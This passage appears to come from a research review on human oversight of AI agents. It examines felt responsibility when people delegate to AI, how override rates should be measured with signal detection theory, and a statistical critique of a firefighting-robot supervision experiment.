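Participants with only one available action made the best decisions, which was inevitable because the AI always left the right action available. Those with two or four actions did no detectably better than those with six. In this task, the only restriction that improved decisions was also the only one that lowered felt responsibility.

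Faas and colleagues warn designers against assuming that leaving people two options is enough. If an AI offers one sensible action and one absurd one, the person has no real influence on the result, and it would be unreasonable to hold her responsible for it. She might still feel responsible, since participants with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six.

### Letting the agent decide

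Two studies used the hospital simulation to compare working alone with the three team designs, in which the agent advises, divides the patients with the human or decides about all of them. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tested 21 people with no medical training. They placed 16 patients in each round, with three intensive care beds and six ward beds. Everyone worked alone first, then tried the three designs in random order.

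After each round, participants rated their moral load, meaning the effort of weighing moral principles. One of the statements they judged was about having to make choices they would rather avoid outside the simulation. Moral load was lower when the agent made all the decisions than in any of the other three conditions. Getting advice from the agent or dividing the patients with it did not detectably lower the load compared with working alone.

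Moral load differs from felt responsibility. A doctor may feel fully responsible for a decision that takes no effort because the right answer is obvious. Still, a person who no longer has to choose between two patients has lost one reminder that the outcome depends on her.

Self-rated control did not differ significantly between the four conditions, even though the agent made every decision in one of them. The comparison included only 19 people, and the test result corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. The questionnaire may also have obscured a difference. Van den Bosch and colleagues point out that one item asked participants whether their decisions had led to a good distribution of care. Somebody with no influence over the agent could agree because the patients were placed sensibly, or could answer only for the decisions they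 had made themselves.

The control ratings also did not match team performance. A medical expert had judged in advance which placements complied with the ethical guidelines. Teams complied most often when the human and the agent divided the patients. When the agent decided alone, teams complied less often than with either of the other designs, and not detectably more often than people working without an agent. Participants also liked the agent-alone condition least, and several told the experimenter that they felt less involved.

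Seven health professionals put it more strongly when Van der Waa and colleagues had them do the same task while thinking aloud and then interviewed them. Four had experience as triage volunteers and three worked in hospitals. All of them were uncomfortable when the agent decided alone. They reported feeling no control and less responsibility for the patients than under the other designs. One said, "I do not feel part of a team".

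The agent was following the priorities that each professional had set in the questionnaire. Some noticed this, and it made them trust the agent, but none felt that filling in the questionnaire had given them control. This is a problem for the idea that people can exercise meaningful control through instructions they give in advance, because Van der Waa and colleagues accept such control only if people experience it.

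The lay participants and the professionals may disagree less than their answers suggest. A questionnaire about overview and time pressure can miss a complaint that people readily make in an interview, and the lay participants' remarks to the experimenter agreed with the professionals' answers. Professionals may also have a clearer idea of what they lose when a machine places the patients, because placing patients is part of their work. Both explanations are only plausible, since one study had seven participants and the other had 21. The professionals also tried the designs in a fixed order, with the autonomous agent last, so tiredness may have added to their discomfort.

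The professionals felt very responsible when the agent only advised them. Their average agreement with "I felt responsible for the well-being of patients" was 4.6 out of 5. Yet many took the agent's disagreement as a sign that they should change their decision. They thought of its advice as the view of doctors in general, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best". People can evidently feel highly responsible and still defer to a machine, perhaps because they want the best for the patient.

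When the agent divided the patients with them, the average fell slightly, to 4.2 among the six who tried this design. All six liked being able to overrule the agent's allocation and said it added to their sense of control, but several left it unchanged. Two said they did so because reading the agent's explanations took too long, and one chose to so that the patients would get care sooner. Five found it hard to keep an overview of all the patients because they could no longer use the beds the agent had filled.

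Across the designs, the professionals felt responsible for their own decisions but not for all of the team's. Van der Waa and colleagues worry that a person who does not feel responsible for what the agent does will lack the motivation to control it. They also worry that a design that made the professionals feel responsible for everything might lead them to take on more than they could handle, because they wanted to make as many decisions as possible even when they were overloaded.

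### People who choose to delegate

In the triage studies, the researchers decided which designs people worked with. When people can choose, some bring in an agent to lighten their responsibility. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave each participant $10 to divide with a stranger, a standard experiment known as the dictator game. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% did, even though it made the experiment take much longer.

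Participants who used the AI gave significantly less money. They were also more likely to be prosocial, meaning that they generally care about what others get. Tontrup and Sprigman reason that generous people find it more painful to be selfish, so they have more to gain from sharing the blame with an AI. Participants who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to use it, which fits that reasoning.

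Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so the experiment leaves some doubt about whether using it made them more selfish. Those who had already decided to keep most of the money may have involved it to feel better about doing so. Either way, they acted as if responsibility could pass to a machine, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people think only the human can bear it.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, avoided the problem by assigning people to delegate. Participants earned money according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six, so they could gain by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported ten rolls themselves or had a machine report them. The groups that used a machine instructed it in different ways:

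| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls | about 75% |
| They chose a set of example reports to train the machine | about 50% |
| They set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

A second study let 801 participants decide whether to delegate. About half did, regardless of how they could instruct the machine, and the results for those who delegated were almost the same.

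Participants who wrote rules fully controlled every report, and a rule that turned a two into a six was clearly a lie. Even so, fewer of them were honest than in the group that reported for itself, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. Honesty fell much further when people could give a vaguer instruction by turning a dial towards profit. They could then get false reports without having to spell one out. Köbis and colleagues suggest that this makes it easier to cheat without thinking of oneself as a cheat.

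The studies did not directly show that people felt less responsible. Participants answered questions about moral emotions at the end of each study, and their answers showed no clear pattern. Lower felt responsibility is an inference from behaviour, and there are other possible explanations. For example, some people may have set the dial to profit because they took the task to be a game about making money.

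In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that participants asked the machine for more. In a fourth, on reporting income for tax, participants intended the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. If an AI partner made people feel much more responsible than a human one, as the bank studies suggest, participants should have asked the machine to cheat less, but they asked it to cheat as much or slightly more. The most likely explanation is that the bank studies measured how people divide blame once a team is in trouble, while Köbis and colleagues measured what people will ask for when they expect no trouble.

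A supervisor of a firefighting robot is tempted by relief from having to choose between a victim and a crew, rather than by profit. The drop in moral load in the triage simulation suggests that this relief is real, but not everyone wants it. After both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% of participants in the third and fourth studies, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do it themselves next time.

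### Which decisions a supervisor still feels responsible for

When people delegate a decision to an agent, they feel most responsible if they make the final choice and have a real alternative. Taking the agent's advice lowers their sense of responsibility without removing it. They feel little responsibility for decisions by the agent that they can't override, even if it is following their instructions. A human partner would probably lower a supervisor's sense of responsibility more than an AI does, but that doesn't help a victim if the supervisor would have felt even more responsible acting alone.

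The right to overrule an agent lies somewhere between these cases, and the evidence about it is thin. It comes from only six health professionals, who valued the right but felt responsible mainly for their own patients. This became clear only in the interviews, not from their average rating of 4.2 for patients in general. Similarly, a supervisor of the firefighting robot could report a strong sense of responsibility for the mission while feeling little responsibility for the decisions left to the robot.

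If so, she feels least responsible where the team most needs her to, in the morally sensitive decisions that the robot fails to flag and therefore makes itself. She would have to feel responsible for decisions that everyone treats as somebody else's and that the robot's display presents the same way.

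## What counts as intervention and how to judge an override rate

If supervisors feel little responsibility for the decisions a robot makes itself, they will probably let most of those decisions stand. The obvious check is to count how often they override the robot. This is easy to count but hard to interpret, because the count misses some interventions and because the right number of overrides depends on how many decisions needed overriding.

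### Forms of intervention

An intervention is any act by which the supervisor stops, changes or takes over the agent's decision. Suppose the firefighting robot has decided to send a crew in for a victim. The supervisor can veto the order, which keeps the crew out but leaves the victim where he is. She can change it by sending the crew through another entrance. She can also take over the decision, and may well then send the crew in just as the robot would have done. In that case, a researcher who only compared the robot's plan with what happened next would not notice that she had intervened.

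Handing a decision to the robot is also an intervention, because it changes what would have happened, but it leaves the supervisor with less say. If researchers count decisions handed to the robot together with decisions taken from it, the override rate can rise because supervisors are giving decisions away.

Under the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in a Council of Europe document, supervisors of high-risk systems should be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the whole system "in a safe state". Halting cancels the robot's good decisions along with the bad ones, and stopping it in a burning office may not be safe for victims it has yet to find. Halts are also hard to count, since one press of a button may prevent fifty decisions.

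People can also intervene before the mission starts. A brigade that thinks its robot keeps too many rescue decisions can lower the sensitivity score at which the robot hands a decision over. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also counts retraining and redesigning a system as interventions. These changes don't appear as overrides during the next fire, and if they work, the override rate falls because the supervisor has less to correct.

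Gaube and colleagues also include flagging a case and escalating it to someone else. In this report, a flag counts as an intervention only when someone acts on it.

### Why a supervisor leaves a decision alone

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which a person monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do and acts. That decision can be to do nothing. So a supervisor who leaves the rescue decision with the robot may have read its message, thought about it and agreed. She may also have been busy with another victim and never seen the message, or she may have seen it, disagreed and run out of time. These cases are very different morally, but the log records no override in all three.

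In their firefighting simulation, Verhagen and colleagues used the log to calculate an "agreement rate", the proportion of the robot's allocations that participants did not override. They valued the measure because it showed whether people actively intervened. But the rate also includes allocations that participants left alone because they overlooked a message, and they sensibly asked about agreement in a questionnaire as well.

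Organisations that audit real systems have the same difficulty. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises them to record and analyse every override and to review a sample of all logged decisions, for example 10%. An auditor could find decisions in that sample that somebody should have stopped, but would not know why nobody stopped them.

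What to fix depends on why the supervisor missed the decision. An overloaded supervisor needs fewer messages from the robot, while an inexperienced one needs training. In their earlier paper, Verhagen and colleagues asked five experts on meaningful human control about this. All five thought a supervisor who misses a decision because she is overloaded lacks such control. Most thought control was low if she did not realise the decision was morally sensitive, and all wanted to know why she had not realised it.

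Verhagen and colleagues therefore recommend interviewing supervisors after a simulation, and pausing it at random moments to ask what they know about the situation. The pauses should catch some of the decisions that supervisors never noticed. Interviews are less reliable for this, because supervisors cannot explain their response to a message they never saw, and it is more comfortable to say they trusted the robot than to admit they weren't looking. Designers could record deliberate acceptance by adding a button for leaving a decision with the robot. Supervisors might soon press it out of habit, though, and if the robot had to wait for the button, it could no longer act without human input.

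### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory is a standard way to analyse how well people pick out something that matters from a background of things that don't. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check AI systems for inaccurate and unfair outputs. Verhagen and colleagues proposed using it for reallocations. Their scheme covers the decisions that the robot has kept because it classified them as not morally sensitive:

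| | Supervisor takes the decision over | Supervisor leaves it with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Decision is morally sensitive | hit | miss |
| Decision is not morally sensitive | false alarm | correct rejection |

The scheme excludes decisions that the robot gave to the human, so it doesn't count cases where a supervisor hands a sensitive decision back. In the later simulation, Verhagen and colleagues counted these cases as a separate error, an "inappropriate intervention". Other researchers use the same labels differently. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct advice from an AI and a false alarm means accepting incorrect advice.

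Suppose that two supervisors each watch a robot that keeps 100 decisions, 40 of which called for a human. Both supervisors take over 27.

| | First supervisor | Second supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate (out of all 100 decisions) | 27% | 27% |
| Hits | 25 | 11 |
| Misses | 15 | 29 |
| False alarms | 2 | 16 |
| Correct rejections | 58 | 44 |
| Hit rate (hits out of 40) | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| False-alarm rate (false alarms out of 60) | 3.3% | 26.7% |

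The second supervisor did about as well as someone picking 27 of the 100 decisions at random, who could expect about 11 hits and 16 false alarms.

The theory assumes that each decision gives the supervisor an impression of how much it needs a human. These impressions vary, but on average they are stronger for the decisions that do need one. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, one can calculate two numbers from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

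d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first number, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves. It measures the supervisor's sensitivity, meaning her ability to tell the two kinds of decision apart. This is different from moral sensitivity, which is a property of the decision. The second number, c, measures response bias, which is how strong an impression she needs before she acts. She is reluctant to intervene if c is positive and quick to intervene if it is negative.

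For the first supervisor, d′ is 0.319 − (−1.834), or about 2.15. For the second, it is −0.598 − (−0.623), or about 0.025, which is practically zero. Their response biases are similar, at 0.76 and 0.61, so both are rather reluctant to intervene.

A third supervisor has 34 hits and 8 false alarms. Her override rate is 42%, but her d′ is 2.15, the same as the first supervisor's. She is equally good at recognising which decisions need a human, but her c of 0.04 means she is much readier to intervene. Felt responsibility could plausibly raise d′, by making a supervisor watch more carefully, or lower c, by making her need less evidence before she steps in. With a lower c, she would catch more of the decisions that needed her but also take over more that didn't.

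The 27% in the firefighting simulation is a hit rate, because it covers only decisions that, by the study's standard, should have gone to a human. It alone does not show how well participants told those decisions apart from the rest. The second supervisor has almost the same hit rate and cannot tell them apart at all, but her d′ would be 1.53 if she had made 1 false alarm instead of 16.

Verhagen and colleagues recommend two scores, the hit rate and the proportion of interventions that were necessary, which is 93% for the first supervisor and 41% for the second. The hit rate alone is not enough because a supervisor who takes over everything scores 100%, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion. Needless takeovers also use up attention that the supervisor may need for the next victim. Two of the five experts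 whom Verhagen and colleagues consulted thought that false alarms mattered little for meaningful human control. They have a point, since a human who takes over a trivial decision is still in control of it.

How readily a supervisor should intervene depends on how common the sensitive decisions are and on what each kind of error costs. Douer and Meyer use this principle to work out the best response criterion for an operator of an autonomous weapon. In its usual form, the supervisor should take a decision over when her impression is at least β times as likely to come from a decision that needs a human as from one that doesn't, where

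β = (1 − P)/P × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

and P is the proportion of decisions that need a human. Each cost is the loss compared with responding correctly. With P at 0.4, the first factor is 1.5. The first supervisor's results imply a β of about 5.1, so her caution would be ideal only if a needless takeover were 3.4 times as bad as a miss. Few people would accept that where lives are at stake. If a miss were instead ten times as bad as a needless takeover, someone with her ability should take over about 64 of the 100 decisions, including some 25 that did not need her. By that calculation, even a skilled supervisor with an override rate of 27% intervenes far too little.

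These calculations need a fair number of decisions. If a supervisor has no false alarms, z(F) is infinite and d′ cannot be calculated. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the usual remedy of adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so 0 out of 60 becomes 0.5 out of 61. But if only five decisions called for a human, one more button press would raise the uncorrected hit rate by 20 percentage points.

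### Who decides that she should have intervened

The example assumed that somebody knew which 40 decisions called for a human. Testers can arrange this for ordinary errors. The EDPS checklist suggests planting simulated anomalies and measuring how quickly and accurately operators respond. A trainer who feeds the robot a false temperature reading, for example, knows that the operator ought to catch it. Testers can't do the same with a moral decision unless people already agree on the right answer.

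Experts are one possible source, as in the hospital simulation. Firefighters could review the robot's decisions and mark those it should have handed over. They know far more than most people about heat and collapsing roofs, but that knowledge does not settle whether a machine may choose between a victim and a crew, and two experienced officers may disagree. For high-stakes decisions, EDPS recommends independent checks by more than one person, a record of how often they disagree and a tie-break procedure. A tie-break gives the organisation a usable verdict, but the disagreement is still evidence that the case had no clear answer.

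One advantage of written guidelines is that everyone can read them beforehand. Verhagen and colleagues mention a rule against sending firefighters in when it is hot enough for materials there to ignite by themselves. Evaluators can use such a rule to check what the team did, but not to determine who should have decided. Guidelines can also conflict or be impossible to follow in full. Van der Waa and colleagues deliberately gave their simulated hospital too few resources to follow all the medical guidelines at all times, so a doctor had to break some of them. They add that people can behave immorally without breaking any rule.

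For that reason, van der Waa and colleagues also want to compare a team's behaviour with the human's own moral values, for example by asking whether she found it ethically appropriate. This allows for reasonable disagreement, but it also lets the supervisor judge her own performance. If she sees nothing wrong with a robot deciding who gets rescued, she can leave every such decision to the robot and never have a miss. The Ford coordinator whose concern for people's lives faded in the job might also have passed this test.

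Researchers can also ask the public which decisions they are comfortable leaving to a machine. Verhagen and colleagues did this for their simulation and set the threshold at a moral sensitivity of 4.2, where average comfort turned negative. This method gives the public a say, which seems right when they may be the people in the burning building. But comfort can change as people get used to machines, and an average of zero may combine one group that is comfortable with the robot and another that strongly objects to it. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no absolute ground truth for when a human should decide.

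Judging interventions by their results is also difficult. EDPS (2025) defines effective oversight of automated decisions as human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. That is reasonable over many decisions, but in a single case a robot's reckless choice can turn out well by luck. People also have to agree on what a good outcome is, and Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that even fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. They warn that without a concrete standard, people can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one.

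Researchers can guard against hindsight by fixing the standard before they look at the data, but their choice of standard still affects the result. If a stricter brigade held that 80 of the 100 decisions called for a human, including all 27 that the first supervisor took over, her hit rate would drop from 62.5% to 34%. If a more relaxed brigade held that only 30 did, including 25 of those 27, her hit rate would rise to 83%, even though her actions were the same. It is therefore worth calculating the hit rate under several defensible standards and giving most weight to decisions that count as misses under all of them.

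## The firefighting experiment

The figure of 27% comes from an experiment in which Verhagen and colleagues had 72 people supervise two firefighting robots in simulated office buildings. One robot kept every decision with a predicted moral sensitivity of up to 5.0 on the scale from 0 to 6, while the other kept only those up to 3.5. Verhagen and colleagues considered 4.2 the appropriate limit, so the more autonomous robot regularly kept decisions that a human should have made. Participants could correct this only by taking over those decisions.

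### Two missions

Each participant did one mission with each robot. The order of the robots, the building each one searched and its name (Brutus or Titus) varied between participants. Apart from their thresholds, the robots behaved identically. They followed firefighting guidelines as far as they could and always went to the nearest unexplored office.

Each building had 14 offices, with fires and with victims who were mildly or critically injured. Participants knew the number of victims in one building but not in the other. The building would collapse after 150 minutes, but a minute in the simulation took six seconds, so a mission lasted at most a quarter of an hour. Four kinds of decision came up:

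- whether to keep searching for victims or switch to fighting the fire, which came up four times, 20 minutes apart
- whether to put out the fire or evacuate first, when the robot found a mildly injured victim in a burning office
- whether to send in firefighters to find the source of the fire, which came up once, after 30 minutes
- whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim

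For each decision, the robot sent a message with the situation, the options, the predicted sensitivity and its proposal for who should decide. Participants could change the allocation with a button. *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent* (Pandeva, 2024), a student project that used the same simulation, reproduces some of the messages. When the robot kept a decision, it explained that the sensitivity was below its threshold and added that "you can also reallocate the decision to yourself". If the messages in the main experiment were similar, participants who read them knew that they could take over, but also read, each time the robot kept a decision, that it was not sensitive enough to need them.

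Firefighters always turned back when participants sent them into too much danger, so nobody could die because of a bad order. Participants rescued between 82% and 100% of the victims, and most rescued all of them. The robot's autonomy had no detectable effect on the number of rescues.

### From 54 raters to a threshold

The robots' estimates of moral sensitivity came from the survey of 54 people. Each rater scored two versions of each of the four decisions on a scale from 0 to 6, then described what would have to change for them to give a much higher or lower score. Verhagen and colleagues collected 1,153 data points. The eight scores from each rater account for only 432 of these, so most of the rest probably came from the changes that raters described. In both versions of the rescue decision, for example, the building had 30 minutes left, so the survey could show the effect of more or less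 time only through the changes that raters imagined.

The formula for the rescue decision has three counterparts. For the choice between searching and fighting the fire, it is

M = 0.37 + 3.74·Vu + 4.63·V1 + 4.65·Vm + 0.002·R + 0.39·L

For the choice between putting out the fire and evacuating first, it is

M = 2.20 + 0.31·V − 0.41·Sn − 2.22·Ss + 1.73·L

For sending in firefighters to find the source, it is

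M = 3.58 + 2.27·Vu + 3.76·V1 + 3.26·Vm − 0.020·R − 0.61·Th − 1.48·Tl

M and R mean the same as in the rescue formula, and V is the number of victims. The remaining terms are 1 if a condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Vu, V1 and Vm stand for an unknown number of victims, one victim and several victims. L means nobody has found the source of the fire. Sn and Ss mean smoke is spreading at normal speed or slowly, rather than fast. Th and Tl mean the temperature is above or below the safety threshold, rather than close to it.

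Raters evidently cared most about whether anyone was inside. In the first of these formulas, one victim adds 4.63 points compared with an empty building, and further victims add only 0.02. In the last formula, several victims score half a point lower than one victim. This difference is hard to defend morally and may just be noise.

The threshold of 4.2 came from the same survey, in which raters also scored their comfort with the robot deciding, from −3 to +3. Verhagen and colleagues fitted a line to comfort against sensitivity and used the sensitivity at which comfort crossed zero. They chose 3.5 and 5.0 for the two robots because these are round numbers at roughly equal distances on either side of 4.2.

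The researchers give no margin of error for the 4.2 threshold. They argue that a different threshold would hardly affect their results, since they used it only to calculate how often participants behaved correctly. That is true of the results on trust and agreement, but the 27% depends directly on the threshold, and many of the decisions that the more autonomous robot kept had scores between 4.1 and 4.4.

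### A victim near the fire

Suppose the robot finds a critically injured victim near the source of the fire, with 30 minutes left and the temperature above the safety threshold. The rescue formula gives

M = 6.47 − 0.050·30 − 1.91·0 − 0.48·1 = 6.47 − 1.50 − 0.48 = 4.49

The less autonomous robot hands this decision to the human because 4.49 is above its threshold of 3.5, while the more autonomous robot keeps it because 4.49 is below its threshold of 5.0. A supervisor who leaves the decision with the more autonomous robot has missed an intervention, because 4.49 is also above 4.2.

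Small differences in the time left can change this verdict. With 36 minutes left, the score is 4.19 and the supervisor is right to leave the decision alone. With 19 minutes left, the score is 5.04 and the robot hands the decision over on its own. For a victim near the fire, the supervisor therefore has something to correct only if the robot arrives within a window of about 16 minutes, which lasted about a minute and a half in real time.

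Many of the decisions counted as missed were probably not about rescues. In the building with an unknown number of victims, the choice between searching and fighting the fire scored between 4.2 and 4.8 for most of the mission, so the more autonomous robot made it itself each time. In the other building, the same choice scored above 5.0 and went to the human. After 30 minutes, with the temperature close to the threshold, sending in firefighters to find the source scored 4.44 where participants knew that there were several victims and 3.45 where they didn't know the number. The 27% is therefore an average over quite different decisions, some of which look more like tactics than a choice between a victim and a crew.

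### How often participants took over

On average, participants took over 26.99% of the decisions scoring 4.2 or more that the more autonomous robot had kept. Participants differed widely, with a standard deviation of 29.70 percentage points. Because that is larger than the average and nobody can take over less than 0%, many participants probably took over none. If all 72 participants faced at least one such decision, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 20% to 34%.

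Each person's percentage also rests on few decisions. The published statistics imply about 1,890 decisions, or 13 per mission. The more autonomous robot should have handed over perhaps four of those 13. One takeover out of four is 25%, so the typical participant stepped in about once.

Participants supervised two robots. The more autonomous one allocated 18.58% of decisions to them and the less autonomous one 70.62%. Yet only 38 of the 72 participants (52.78%) said afterwards that they had noticed a difference between the robots.

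The table compares the two robots. For agreement, Verhagen and colleagues published only average ranks, which come from ordering all 144 missions from lowest to highest agreement.

| Measure | More autonomous robot | Less autonomous robot | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's capacity (0–7) | 5.65 | 5.92 | no |
| Moral trust in the robot (0–7) | 5.44 | 5.81 | yes |
| Agreement that participants reported (average rank) | 64.6 | 80.4 | yes |
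| Allocations that participants did not override (average rank) | 57.7 | 87.3 | yes |
| Control score (0–100%) | 46.9% | 50.6% | yes |

Ratings of moral trust use words such as "ethical", "sincere" and "principled", while ratings of trust in capacity use words such as "reliable" and "skilled". Participants rated the more autonomous robot slightly lower on moral trust, but still high. Given that trust, it isn't surprising that they left most of its decisions alone.

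Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people would rather be more involved than have a more autonomous robot. Participants overrode the more autonomous robot's allocations more often, which supports this conclusion. Their stated preferences are weaker evidence. Of the 38 people who noticed a difference between the robots, 22 preferred the less autonomous one, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and 5 had no preference. The 22 are 58% of those who noticed but only 31% of all participants. If people had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 11 would occur about 8% of the time.

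Two student projects, each with 40 participants, recorded interventions in the same simulation. Ibanez (2024), in *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time influence human supervision*, compared standard explanations with ones that became shorter as the mission went on. Participants overrode 6% of all the robot's allocations with the standard explanations and 2.85% with the shortening ones, but the difference was not significant. These rates are not directly comparable with the 27% because they include allocations that nobody had reason to change. In addition, the robot's threshold was 4.1, so it already handed over nearly everything that a human should have decided. Pandeva tested explanations of the robot's general rules for allocating decisions and also found no significant effect on how often participants disagreed with it.

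### Explaining the consequences

The main experiment also varied what the robots explained. One group of participants received only the basic message. A second group also saw a chart of how much each feature, such as the temperature, had raised or lowered the predicted sensitivity compared with an average case. A third group saw the possible good and bad consequences of both options, which Verhagen and colleagues had written in advance. Each participant received the same kind of explanation from both robots.

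Participants who saw the possible consequences of a decision overrode the robots significantly more often than either of the other groups, mostly by making the decision themselves. With the more autonomous robot, their rate of takeovers rose once the sensitivity passed 4.1, while the rates in the other two groups stayed flat. All three groups saw the sensitivity score in the basic message, but only the people who also saw the possible consequences seem to have acted on differences in the score.

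To find out what kind of overriding accounted for the effect, Verhagen and colleagues pooled all the decisions and ran a chi-square test, which compares how often each response occurred with how often it would occur if explanations made no difference. The result was 27.90 (p < 0.0001). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test assumes that every decision is independent, and each person contributed about 26. Someone who likes to be in charge will take over repeatedly, and each takeover is counted as separate evidence about the explanation.

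The size of the problem depends on how similar one person's decisions are to each other. If the correlation between any two of them were only 0.1, the usual correction would divide the test result by about 3.5. That leaves 7.9, which is below the 9.5 needed for significance at the 5% level. The effect is also small, with a Cramér's V of 0.086 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

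A separate analysis avoided most of this problem by using one agreement rate per person and robot, and it still found an effect of explanations (p < 0.05). So the consequences probably did make people step in more, but the evidence is much weaker than the p-value from the pooled test suggests.

The finding that the effect grew with sensitivity is more tentative still. It comes from a graph that splits the decisions into narrow ranges of sensitivity, with an average of 25 decisions per group in each range and sometimes as few as 12. Verhagen and colleagues did not test the trend. Before the experiment, they predicted that explaining consequences would lower agreement especially with the more autonomous robot, but the effect did not differ significantly between the robots.

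It is also uncertain whether the explanations made people better at judging when to step in. Participants who saw the consequences took over more decisions in most ranges of sensitivity, including some where the robot was entitled to decide. They may simply have become more willing to intervene, which would raise both hits and false alarms. A rise only above a sensitivity of 4.1 would suggest that they also became better at picking the right decisions to take over, if it holds up in a larger sample.

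### Participants' reasons

Verhagen and colleagues interviewed 22 of the participants about why they had or hadn't stepped in. Those who left decisions alone mostly said that they trusted the robot and found it competent, predictable and ethical, whichever explanation they had received. The reasons for taking decisions over varied more:

| Explanation | Task performance and safety | The robot's capability and alignment | Human control and responsibility |
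|---|---|---|---|
| Basic message only | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Effect of each feature | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Possible consequences | 0 | 5 | 5 |

One participant who saw the consequences took over a decision because "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". Another, who had only the basic message, did not understand how the robot calculated sensitivity and so judged each situation separately. A supervisor can reasonably intervene without accepting the robot's measure of sensitivity, but some of this participant's interventions may have counted as errors by the standard of 4.2.

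Nobody who received only the basic message mentioned responsibility as a reason. This is weak evidence, since the table contains only 24 reasons. The interviews also came after questionnaires that asked about moral responsibility, so participants had just been thinking about it. But this was true of all three groups, so it does not explain why only those who received more than the basic message mentioned responsibility.

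The reasons suggest two explanations for the low rate of takeovers. Some people judged that the robot would decide well and let it continue the mission. Others might have wanted to decide themselves but had too little information. Verhagen and colleagues consider both explanations, mentioning overtrust and a lack of understanding, but the experiment cannot separate them.

### A control score set by its weakest component

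Verhagen and colleagues also wanted a single number for how much meaningful human control each participant had. They measured five components, converted each to a scale from 0 to 1 and took the lowest:

control = min(a, b, c, d, e)

| Component | Measure | How often it was the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| a. Operational control | seven statements about matters such as overview, time pressure and comfort | 19.05% |
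| b. Involvement | quiz about the state of the mission | 19.05% |
| c. Understanding of the robot | quiz about what the robot had found and how it allocated decisions | 39.46% |
| d. Interaction with the robot | proportion of correct responses to its allocations | 10.20% |
| e. Understanding of moral responsibility | two ratings of responsibility | 12.24% |

Taking the lowest value makes some sense, because a supervisor who understands the robot perfectly but cannot operate the override has no control over it, and an average would hide this. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, illustrates the drawback with two imaginary operators. An overloaded operator does well on everything except interacting with the robot, where she scores 0, so her total is 0. An inexperienced operator is weak on three components,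 scoring 2 on each, so his total is 2. The first operator has less control by this measure, but she needs help with only one thing. Verhagen therefore recommends looking at all the components and not just the total.

The quiz about the robot determined the control score more often than any other component, and some of its questions were about details such as the office where the robot had found a mildly injured man. A supervisor could forget this and still be in control. Each mission had eight questions about the robot, so one wrong answer lowered that component by 12.5 percentage points, while the difference in control between the two robots was less than four points.

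The score also partly favours the less autonomous robot by design. That robot handed over every decision above 3.5, so it never kept one that participants should have taken, and anyone who accepted all its allocations scored 100% for interaction. Anyone who did the same with the more autonomous robot lost points for every decision between 4.2 and 5.0. Interaction was the weakest component in 18.92% of cases with the more autonomous robot and 1.37% with the other, partly because only the more autonomous robot kept decisions that participants needed to take back. However, participants who had to make more decisions themselves were more likely to have operational control as their weakest component, so the comparison doesn't entirely favour the less autonomous robot.

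Even with the more autonomous robot, the interaction component is lenient, because participants score on it for leaving ordinary decisions alone as well as for taking over sensitive ones. If about nine of the 13 decisions in a mission needed no intervention, a participant who never touched the override button would score roughly 70%. With the hit rate that Verhagen had proposed earlier, the average for this component would have been 27%. The control score is the average of the lowest components, which can't be higher than the average of any one component, so the score for the more autonomous robot would have been at most 27% instead of 46.9%. A hit rate would not have worked for the less autonomous robot, because no hits were possible.

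Explaining the consequences did not significantly raise the control score, although Verhagen and colleagues had expected it to. In the group that saw consequences, interaction was the weakest component less often than in the other groups, but operational control was the weakest more often. The researchers suggest that intervening more put participants under greater strain. If so, an explanation that prompts people to intervene can also make their job harder.

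### The missing responsibility ratings

Verhagen and colleagues do not report how responsible participants felt, so their results do not show that people felt responsible and did nothing. The paper comes close to saying this when it describes participants as having "struggled to act upon their assumed responsibility".

After each mission, participants rated from 1 to 7 how morally responsible they held themselves for bad outcomes, such as the loss of victims or risks to firefighters. They then rated the robot in the same way. Verhagen and colleagues used the average of the two ratings as the responsibility component of the control score.

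As Verhagen and colleagues describe it, the average is hard to interpret because it can be the same for a supervisor who accepts responsibility and one who denies it. A participant who gives herself 7 and the robot 1 gets an average of 4, as does one who gives himself 1 and the robot 7. Someone who holds both fully responsible gets the highest possible score. The measure would make more sense if they had reversed the robot's rating before averaging, but they don't mention doing so.

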